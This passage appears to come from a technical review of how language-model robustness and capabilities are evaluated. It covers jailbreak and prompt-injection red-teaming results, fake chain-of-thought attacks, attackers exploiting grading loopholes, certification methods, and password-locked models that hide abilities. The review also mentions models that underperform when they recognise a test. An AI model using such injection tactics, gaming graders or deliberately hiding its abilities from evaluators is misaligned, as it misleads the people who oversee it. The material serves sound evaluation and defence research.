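The exact cause of catastrophic overfitting remains unsettled. Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that it happens when a few pixels carry most of the gradient and the threat model lets every pixel change by the full amount. They measure how widely the gradient g is spread with

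PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g and ‖g‖₂ is its overall length. PR₁ is roughly the number of pixel values that matter. It is 1 when a single value carries the whole gradient, and d when all d values in the image carry equal shares. The angle between the gradient and the FGSM step has a cosine of √(PR₁/d).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If 100 of them carry nearly all the gradient in equal shares, the cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient is about 0.18, which is an angle of about 80 degrees. Most of the step then changes values that have almost no effect on the loss, at least close to the original image.

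In the same experiments, training did not collapse when the limit was on the overall length of the change instead of on each pixel. But the length limit was also much smaller. It was 32/255, or 0.13, while a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74, about 14 times as large. Mehouachi and Jabari also tried a range of limits between these two types. Those closest to the per-pixel limit only delayed the collapse, while those closer to the length limit prevented it but left the classifier less robust. Their method adjusts the type of limit during training according to how concentrated the gradient is. An earlier remedy, which adds random noise before the FGSM step, works less well as the allowed change grows.

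### Fine-tuning on AdvPrompter's attacks

AdvPrompter can generate a dataset of attacks quickly, which makes it a more practical source of training data for language models than methods such as GCG, which run a separate search for each attack. In 2024, Paulus and colleagues generated such a dataset and fine-tuned target models to refuse the requests in it. AdvPrompter's success rate with one attempt then fell from 43.3% to 0.9% on Vicuna-7B and from 58.7% to 0.0% on Mistral-7B.

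Paulus and colleagues write in their abstract that such fine-tuning can make models more robust against jailbreaking attacks in general. These figures support only the narrower claim in their introduction, that robustness increased "against our attack". AdvPrompter's suffixes have a recognisable style, typically with a framing such as "as part of a lecture". A target that learned to refuse harmful requests framed this way could reduce the success rate to almost zero, but it might still comply when given GCG's gibberish suffixes or when a person argues with it over several messages. Training AdvPrompter again, against the hardened target, would be a harder test because the new generator could search for suffixes missing from the fine-tuning data.

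The hardened models kept high scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have done broad damage. But MMLU would probably not reveal whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests for lecture material, because its questions rarely resemble such requests. Over-refusal matters whenever attack success is measured, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%.

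### How OpenAI separated training and test attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections written by GPT-Red, the attacker it had trained through self-play. OpenAI had already used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.2 and later models, so comparisons between recent models don't show the full effect of this kind of training.

Wallace and colleagues ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by average success rate. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This prevents GPT-5.6 from doing well just by memorising particular attacks, and it makes the test harder than a random split would. However, GPT-Red generated both halves, so both reflect the tactics it tends to use.

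They also excluded one dataset from each broad area, such as web search and function calling, from this training, along with all agentic coding tasks, in which the model edits files and runs commands for the user. Testing on the excluded tasks shows whether resistance learned in some kinds of work carries over to others.

On the held-out attacks, datasets and domains, GPT-5.6's average success rate as a defender rose above 50% during training and reached 89% in the best case. If success means that the attack failed, the attacks still worked between 11% and almost 50% of the time. Some of the attacks counted as working may have been graded incorrectly. The attacks are also unusually strong, so these rates would overstate how often GPT-5.6 fails against typical GPT-Red attacks.

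### GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6

In another test, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection competition and let GPT-Red query each model and revise its attacks in response. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test did not include the system-level protections in OpenAI's products.

On the same type of scenario, GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI's post *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) gives the 84% as a share of scenarios, while the figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts, so the two can't be compared directly. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 46% of scenarios.

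The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red never trained against GPT-5.6 and could adapt to it only through its queries during the test.

A smaller self-play experiment suggests that this matters. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker then switched to new ones. An evaluator who froze the attacker's weights and measured its success rate during a dip could easily mistake resistance to one strategy for general robustness. To test GPT-5.6 for this, an evaluator could resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the defender and measure GPT-Red's success rate again.

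GPT-5.6 does best against direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI reports that the model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Wallace and colleagues also found that resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9% with GPT-5.6. In these attacks, the attacker writes text that resembles the target's own reasoning so that the target will act on it. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this type of attack, so OpenAI could train later models to resist it.

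Five of the six benchmarks for direct injections consist of attacks by GPT-Red. The sixth, TensorTrust, uses attacks that people wrote for an online game. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six, so at least some of its improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks. The two models differ in more than training on those attacks, so other changes in training may have contributed to the improvement.

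Attackers trained on direct injections also exploited loopholes in the grading. In one example, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common. A target that trains on them may learn to pass the grader's checks, which lowers the attacker's success rate without making the target safer.

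A stronger attacker seems to provide better training data. In controlled experiments with a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: a prompted model, a prompted model that could query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and was the most robust to held-out direct injections by the end. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for lost capabilities and excessive refusals and found neither, which is better evidence against over-refusal than a knowledge test alone.

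### Human attacks on GPT-5.6

Human attackers provide a test from outside the training loop. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed set from the 2025 competition, after a person corrected the one grading error. But people wrote those attacks against earlier models and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a less favourable result. Its test used 1,130 attacks, selected because they transferred well between models. They came from a newer set of 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools, created by Gray Swan, the security company that organised the same competition. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, an attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. Against the smaller versions, Terra and Luna, the success rates within 15 attempts were 30.4%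 and 43.9%.

GPT-5.5's rate within 15 attempts was 20.8%, almost the same as Sol's. OpenAI's own tests against GPT-Red had found a clear improvement between the two models. The lack of one here suggests that much of that improvement was specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

These results call for caution because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and tested its models through public services, where safeguards may have differed between the two models. Choosing attacks that transfer well may also favour those that work on both old and new models. The 20.0% is still a valid lower bound for that service on those scenarios, provided the successes were real.

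The two companies' results also contradict each other less than they appear to. Single human attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time, similar to GPT-Red's rate of under 4%, although the scenarios differed. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario, a 3.1% rate would give a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The measured rate was 20.0%, which suggests that successes cluster in the scenarios where GPT-5.6 is weakest.

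### What the 2026 system cards measure

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing its tests of the new model, Anthropic reports that the model failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan attacks, with no additional safeguards. The card also gives results for three other tests, all run by Anthropic. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded when Opus 5 used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons before acting.

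| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Broken, safeguards off | Broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, optimised on the same scenarios against earlier models | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Shade, optimised directly on the test scenarios | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Shade is an attack tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. In the coding test, it had already practised on the scenarios but not on Opus 5. The test of GPT-5.6 was almost the reverse, because that model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact deployment and risks detection with every attempt.

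The coding result differs greatly depending on whether the evaluator counts attempts or scenarios. Without safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). A developer that published only the per-attempt rate could make the model look almost unbreakable.

Opus 5 was also much harder to break than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which failed in 23 of the 40 coding scenarios. Part of that difference may come from the attacker, Shade, which was optimised against earlier models and may work better against them. The browser test gives separate evidence of improvement, with Opus 4.8 failing in 81 of the 129 scenarios and Opus 5 in 11. Anthropic had kept those scenarios out of training.

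Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In the browser test, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, failed in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with the full safeguards, which are probes that look for injected instructions in incoming material and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The product always runs at least the probes, so the results without safeguards measure the model's own resistance, not the product's.

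Small differences between these counts mean little. In the coding test, Mythos 5 failed in 8 scenarios without the probes and in 11 with them. This increase is probably due to chance, because the probes are unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable and the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%.

Success rates are hard to compare between companies because developers use different tests. VentureBeat compared the published safety documents for an earlier group of models and found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 with a Gray Swan benchmark, Shade and its own browser scenarios, while OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connected services. A difference between their results could come from the attacks as easily as from the models.

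For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work across many harmful requests. That figure measures effort, and we can't use it to put a bound on robustness without a record of what the search found.

OpenAI describes its later model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". A comparison like this ranks two models but doesn't bound the failure rate of either. To interpret it, a reader needs to know which attacker produced the result, how many attempts it had, which safeguards were running, and whether Astra had trained on that attacker's output.

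## What failed attacks show and what a guarantee requires

When every attack on a target fails, the inequality from the first section gives only that V, the worst-case failure rate, is at least 0%, which is true of any target. The failed attacks can put an upper bound on how often the target fails on inputs like those tested. An upper bound on V requires a proof that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

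### Why a list of failed attacks proves so little

Suppose an evaluator tries n attacks on one goal and the target f resists all of them. Let a* be another attack that the threat model allows. Now imagine a second target f′, with

f′(a) = f(a) for every input a except a*, and f′(a*) = the unwanted answer.

The two targets give identical replies to every attack on the list, so the evaluator gets the same record from both. But f′ fails on this goal and f may not, so the record alone cannot show that the goal is safe. An attacker that reads each reply before choosing its next attempt cannot tell the targets apart either, because identical replies lead it to identical attempts. The argument applies to each goal separately, so a null result on every goal is consistent with any V from 0% to 100%.

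Failed attacks guarantee robustness only if they include every attack the threat model allows. If the threat model allows any 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 attacks to test.

An evaluator needs further assumptions to conclude more than that the tested attacks failed. Assuming that those attacks are a random sample from some population lets the evaluator bound the average failure rate in that population. To bound the worst case, the evaluator needs facts about how the target computes its answers.

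### The rule of three

Let Q be the distribution from which the evaluator draws test prompts, and let p be the probability that a prompt from Q makes the target fail. If the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero successes. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

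p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For ten prompts it gives 30%, while the exact value is 25.9%. For several hundred prompts the two are almost equal.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this calculation to tests of language models. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The bound is correct, but a test of this size can miss rare failures. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass 59.4% of the time.

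| True failure rate per prompt | Chance of no failure in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to measure failures that occur once in 100 prompts but not those that occur once in 1,000.

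The bound also applies only to prompts drawn from Q. Even if the average failure rate is below 0.57%, a single prompt could work every time, and an attacker will look for that prompt instead of sampling at random. For ordinary use, too, the bound holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries, using a similarity score based on shared words. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the user queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

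### How much a failed attack should change a belief

An evaluator may want to know which of two descriptions fits a model better: H1, that its risk is elevated, or H0, that its risk is acceptable. Let q1 be the probability that a given test procedure elicits harm if H1 is true, and q0 the same probability if H0 is true. After n independent trials with no success, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

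The new odds of H1 against H0 are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. For AdvBench, with q1 at 0.1% and q0 at 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower their probability of elevated risk (H1) from 50% to 44%.

A skilled attacker can provide far more evidence in one trial. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, then Λ is 0.1/0.9, and one failed attack lowers the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 10%. At the rates in the AdvBench example, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts for the same reduction.

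If the attacker breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe models, it fails on one in ten of each, so Λ is 1 and a failure gives no evidence of safety. Failures by an attacker that almost never succeeds on anything are equally uninformative, as AmpleGCG's were against Circuit Breakers.

Kaur concludes that evaluators should measure a test's worth by the difference between q1 and q0 rather than by attack success rate. This is right for interpreting failed attacks, but it doesn't apply when evaluators use successful ones as a lower bound on V. A working attack proves that the target fails on that goal, even if the same attack works on every other model.

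The amount of evidence an evaluator needs depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the initial odds of elevated risk are O, then a test with no failures justifies deployment only when Λ is at most 1/(L · O). Here Λ is the probability of seeing no failures if risk is elevated, divided by the probability if it is not. For L = 100 and even odds, Λ must be 0.01 or less. Meeting that standard takes 915 prompts without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

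One of Kaur's more surprising claims is that a null result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. If 520 prompts are used to compare possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a null result provides 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as a single failure does. But a single failure also favours the lower rate in this example, because we would expect about five failures at 1% and about 2.6 at 0.5%.

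### Counting campaigns and checking the attacker

Evaluators can easily overcount the number of trials, n. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one in light of the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages are not independent and do not all have the same chance of success. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. If the evaluator wrongly counts 100 failed messages as 100 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 3% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on a campaign's chance of success, and five failed campaigns lower it to 45%.

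To estimate q1, the evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the flaw the test is meant to find. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a null result means that the target is robust or that the attack doesn't work.

Small mistakes can greatly reduce a strong attack's success rate. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a version of GCG called I²-GCG and tested it on a Llama 3 model behind a filter that rejects improbable text. With 100 search steps, it succeeded on 88.0% of goals. When the search divided the prompt into tokens differently from the deployed system, success fell to 9.3%. When the search did not account for the filter, success fell to 8.0%.

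An undefended control would probably expose the tokenisation error, since the attack would do badly there too. It wouldn't show that the attack fails to account for the filter, because an attack designed for an undefended model should work well on one. The control therefore needs the same defences as the target.

The attacker's success rate on a control can also overstate q1 for the target if the target detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The null result is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

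### Where the likelihood ratio is weakest

Estimating q0, the chance that a campaign succeeds against an acceptable model, requires a model known to be acceptable. Using attacks to establish that would be circular, because the calculation is supposed to weigh that same kind of evidence. Kaur recommends using an upper limit on q0 to be cautious. If q1, the chance of success against a model with elevated risk, is 90%, one failed campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by 9 when q0 is 10%, by 5 when it is 50%, and by 2 when it is 80%. Kaur's rates for skilled campaigns are illustrative, and no published attacker has had both rates measured.

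Errors in q1 can matter just as much. Suppose an attacker succeeds in all ten campaigns on the positive control. Setting q1 to 100% would make Λ zero, so a single failed campaign would prove the target acceptable. But the 95% lower bound on q1 after ten successes is only 74%. Using that bound and a q0 of 10%, the failed campaign divides the odds by about 3.5.

The formula also assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often contain groups of prompts built from one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

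1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a null result rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure.

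Sampling several responses per prompt causes a similar problem. In an example Kaur takes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response is unknown because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If each flagged prompt had between one and five harmful responses, the sample's rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

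### Complete verification

Complete verifiers, like the solver that found smaller changes than AutoAttack did, can prove that no attack exists within a given limit. The argument about f and f′ does not apply to them because they use the network's weights.

Many verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, x), so it passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. Within each of these two states the unit is linear. If the verifier knew the state of every unit, the whole network would be linear and the question would be easy. But 1,000 units have 2^1000 combinations of states. Wu and colleagues describe the usual way to avoid checking them all:

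1. The verifier calculates a lower and an upper bound on each unit's input over all allowed images. If both bounds have the same sign, only one state is possible.
2. For every other unit, it replaces the ReLU with a triangle of input and output values that contains the true function.
3. It solves the simplified problem. If even this looser version allows no change of label, the real network doesn't either, and the proof is complete.
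4. If the solution is a real attack, the verifier reports it. Otherwise it picks a unit, creates one problem for each state, and repeats the steps on both.

The triangle often makes the third step inconclusive. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 2, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.67 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The solver can combine such errors into an apparent attack that doesn't work on the real network. Splitting the unit into its two states removes the error, but every split can double the work.

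Wu and colleagues ran their best single configuration on 990 verification questions, with one hour of processor time for each, and it settled 730. On the three small digit classifiers that they also used to check AutoAttack, it settled 136 of 270. These tests date from 2022 and ran on ordinary processors, so they don't show what newer verifiers can do on graphics processors.

If an image has been neither proven safe nor broken by an attack, the target model's robustness on it is unknown. Suppose a verifier proves 40 of 100 images safe, attacks break 35, and the other 25 remain unresolved. The model's robust accuracy on those 100 images is then between 40% and 65%.

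### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a network's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its standard form for images in 2019. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of an image gets the correct label. If p is above one half, no change shorter than

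R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the returned label. Here the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Chen and colleagues derive this result by finding the worst classifier consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. Noisy copies of the original and altered images then come from two overlapping distributions. The worst classifier gives its correct answers in the region where copies of the altered image are rarest compared with copies of the original. With normal noise, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Its probability is p for the original image. For the altered image, it is

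p_adv = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).

The correct label keeps its majority as long as p_adv is above one half, which requires d to be less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). No classifier with the same p can do worse than this one.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, this radius covers every change of up to about 5/255 per pixel, but not every change of up to 8/255.

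The defender has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 100 noisy copies all get the correct label, then p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.75. If 100,000 copies all do, the radius is 1.91. This is the same arithmetic as the rule of three, with a stricter confidence level. It can support a worst-case guarantee here because the defender chooses the noise, and any small change to the image can alter the distribution of noisy copies only by a provably limited amount.

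The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each prediction takes many passes through that network. More noise doesn't always increase the radius. If raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.80, the radius shrinks from 1.16 to 0.84.

### GREAT Score and generated test inputs

A generator can also supply the images for a robustness test instead of the attacks. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *GREAT Score*, use an image generator to produce pictures with known labels, then score the classifier on each with

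√(π/2) · max(0, score of the correct label − highest score of any other label).

If a classifier gives the correct label 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, the image scores 1.07. The GREAT Score is the average of these scores over generated images. Computing it takes one pass through the classifier per image and no attack, so it ran 800 to 2,000 times as fast as AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues describe each image's score as a certified distance within which no attack can succeed, but their proof doesn't support this. The theorem they use describes how an average changes when the generator's random inputs shift, and they apply it to changes in the finished image, which lies in a different space.

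A classifier's outputs can also become more extreme without any predicted label changing. As the correct label's score approaches 1 and the others approach 0, the GREAT Score of every correctly labelled image approaches 1.25. An image that an attacker can cause the classifier to mislabel with a change of 0.1 would have a supposedly safe distance close to 1.25. In the paper's results, recalibrating the outputs raised one classifier's average from 0.124 to 1.116.

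The score may still help to rank models, though a good ranking doesn't give a lower bound on any model's robustness. Across 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the score's rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66 before recalibration and 0.90 after. Li and colleagues chose the recalibration by matching the ranking to the sizes of changes that an attack had found, so the 0.90 depends on attack results.

### Certificates for language models

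Text has no equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel, so smoothing methods for language models hide, replace or delete parts of the prompt. Chen and colleagues mainly certify a safety detector, a model that reads a request and flags it if it is harmful. In one version, the defender hides each token with probability β and averages the detector's answer over many partly hidden copies. If p is the average for the original request and the attacker replaces d tokens, then

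p_adv ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

With probability β^d, all the replaced tokens are hidden, and the detector's input is the same as it would have been without the attack. The bound assumes that the detector gives the wrong answer in every other case. Suppose β is 0.9 and the detector still flags 95% of the partly hidden copies. After five replacements, the average share flagged is at least 54%, so a detector with a threshold of 50% still flags the request. After six, the lower bound falls to 48% and the certificate fails. This guarantee requires a detector that can recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens.

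Replacing tokens at random gives a certificate at least as strong as hiding them does. With this method, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench. A detector based on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41 tokens for attacks confined to a padded region after the request.

Chen and colleagues also attacked chat models on 50 AdvBench requests, which puts limits from both sides next to each other on one benchmark.

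| Test on AdvBench | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I²-GCG attack on three chat models | None, or one that always processes a prompt in the same way | 0% to 2% of responses are refusals |
| I²-GCG attack on three chat models | Random hiding or replacement of tokens or characters | 62% to 88% of responses are refusals |
| Certificate for a GPT-4o detector | Random replacement of tokens | Any 2.02 replaced tokens, on average |

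The refusal rates are upper bounds on robustness and the certified radius is a lower bound, but they can't be combined into a range because they describe different systems and different suffix lengths. The attack on randomised defences used a suffix of 20 tokens, about ten times the certified radius. Chen and colleagues suspect that the upper bounds of 62% to 88% are very loose, because randomness hinders the search and 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look safe to a detector. The certificate covers only two tokens, so it can't be used to confirm or refute this.

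Some published certificates are invalid. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that classifies many copies of a prompt, each keeping a random subset of its tokens (70% in the main setting), and takes a majority vote. It reports that the defence certifies robustness to an average of 14.6 changed tokens under GCG.

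A single changed token would appear in 70% of the copies, so in the worst case it could decide the vote. Under the paper's proof, a guarantee requires the two classes' vote shares to differ by more than 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that a copy contains no changed token. For one changed token ρ is 0.3, so the difference would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because it can't be more than 1. The theorem instead gives the requirement as 1 − 2ρ, which doesn't follow from the proof. Even that weaker condition would certify at most seven tokens with the 100,000 samples used. The defence lowered GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, but a low success rate for one attack doesn't guarantee robustness.

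SmoothLLM, a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote, has a certificate that depends on an assumption about the attack. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out, the adversarial suffix must be "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this with GCG and PAIR on two 7-billion-parameter models. Success rates fell gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero. One fitted curve was

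ASR(k) = 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043,

which gives 9.7% after ten changed characters and never falls below 4.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's replacement certificate allows a suffix to survive k or more character changes with probability up to ε, which the defender estimates from measured attack success. This is more realistic, but it holds only for attacks at least as fragile as those measured. An attacker who searches for suffixes that survive character changes could find some that do so with probability above ε, and the threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models.

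Other certificates avoid assumptions about the attacker by stating exactly which edits they cover. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of a text to certify classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks how far edits to a text move its embedding. The user lists edits that preserve the meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and edits that change it, such as adding "not". The certificate compares the largest shift from the first list with the smallest shift from the second. This is a proof only because the lists are finite and the checker tries every entry.

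Researchers have also proposed guarantees for wider settings. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses multi-turn conversations. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a smoothing defence that works on closed models and reports that it is effective against adaptive attacks. Tests of this kind can't establish a guarantee, which has to rest on the method's proof and assumptions.

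### Why open-ended rewording falls outside

A person can ask for the same harmful information as a question, a scene in a novel or a request in another language. These versions may share almost no tokens, so a certificate for two or six replaced tokens in one version doesn't cover the others.

Increasing the radius doesn't solve the problem, because a radius large enough to include harmful paraphrases can also include harmless requests. For example, a certificate for any 12 replacements in a harmful 12-token request would cover every 12-token text, including a request for a soup recipe, and the detector would have to flag them all. *AdaptDel* calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

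Certificates for synonyms come closer, because researchers can list the allowed replacements for each word. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes methods that prove a classifier's answer stays the same under every combination of listed substitutions. It also points out that propagandists often keep the words the same and change the context, for example by attaching a real photograph to the wrong event. Certifying a system against that would require a formal rule relating the claim, the evidence and the context, which current tools don't accept.

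Certifying a model against all rewordings of a jailbreak would similarly require a definition of which prompts express the same request, precise enough for a verifier to reason about. If another language model made that decision, the proof would depend on that model's accuracy. A guarantee can avoid this problem by limiting what the system can do regardless of the wording. For example, an agent can commit to a plan before it reads untrusted text, although the text might still corrupt the content of its answer.

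## Trained elicitation in capability evaluations

Failing a capability evaluation doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, just as withstanding a set of attacks doesn't prove that it is robust. These evaluations measure whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network or find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. If the model fails, it may be unable to do the task, or the evaluators may not have found the prompt, tools or training that would bring the ability out. Elicitation is the work of finding them.

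### Capability scores as lower bounds

Let c(m) be the share of tasks that a model completes under elicitation method m, and let M be the set of methods available to the people whose misuse concerns the evaluator. The most that those people could get from the model is

C = max over m in M of c(m).

The score c(m) measured with any single elicitation method m is a lower bound on the model's capability C, just as an attack success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. If a model scores 30% with a plain prompt and 55% with a better one, C is at least 55%. Kaur points out that a test result depends on the elicitation procedure as well as on the model. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on it, which would put the score further below C.

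C takes the best single method for the whole set of tasks, whereas the worst-case failure rate takes the best attack for each goal separately. A separate search for each task could produce correct answers even if the model lacked the ability being tested. On a multiple-choice test, for example, an evaluator who knows the answers could search for a suffix for each question that makes the model output the right letter. The model would then score 100% even if it knew nothing about the subject. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by optimising each attack to work on any question.

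Counting the best of several attempts can cause the same problem. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing gets at least one right answer in ten attempts on 94% of questions. The best of ten is a fair measure only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Users can usually tell in a hacking challenge, where a solution reveals a secret string, but not when a novice asks for advice on a laboratory protocol.

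To elicit a model's capabilities by fine-tuning, an evaluator trains the model once and then tests it on many tasks with ordinary prompts, instead of searching for a good prompt for each task. As with an attack generator, this saves work only if the training carries over to tasks outside the training set.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Evaluators can't normally tell how much an elicitation method has missed, because they don't know what the model is able to do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding the abilities themselves. For most tasks, they proceeded as follows:

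1. They fine-tuned a capable model to do the task well.
2. They trained a much weaker model to imitate its answers, which the weaker model did badly.
3. They trained another copy of the capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weaker model otherwise.
4. They fine-tuned this locked model without using the password and measured how much of its hidden performance returned.

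The locked model's score with the password shows what it can do, so the researchers could measure how far each elicitation method fell short.

The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the letter of a correct option carries much less information than a complete solution.

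The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, provided the demonstrations, the locked model outperformed it but often remained far below its own score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation by Anthropic, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem would be worse for a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of any person or model available to demonstrate them.

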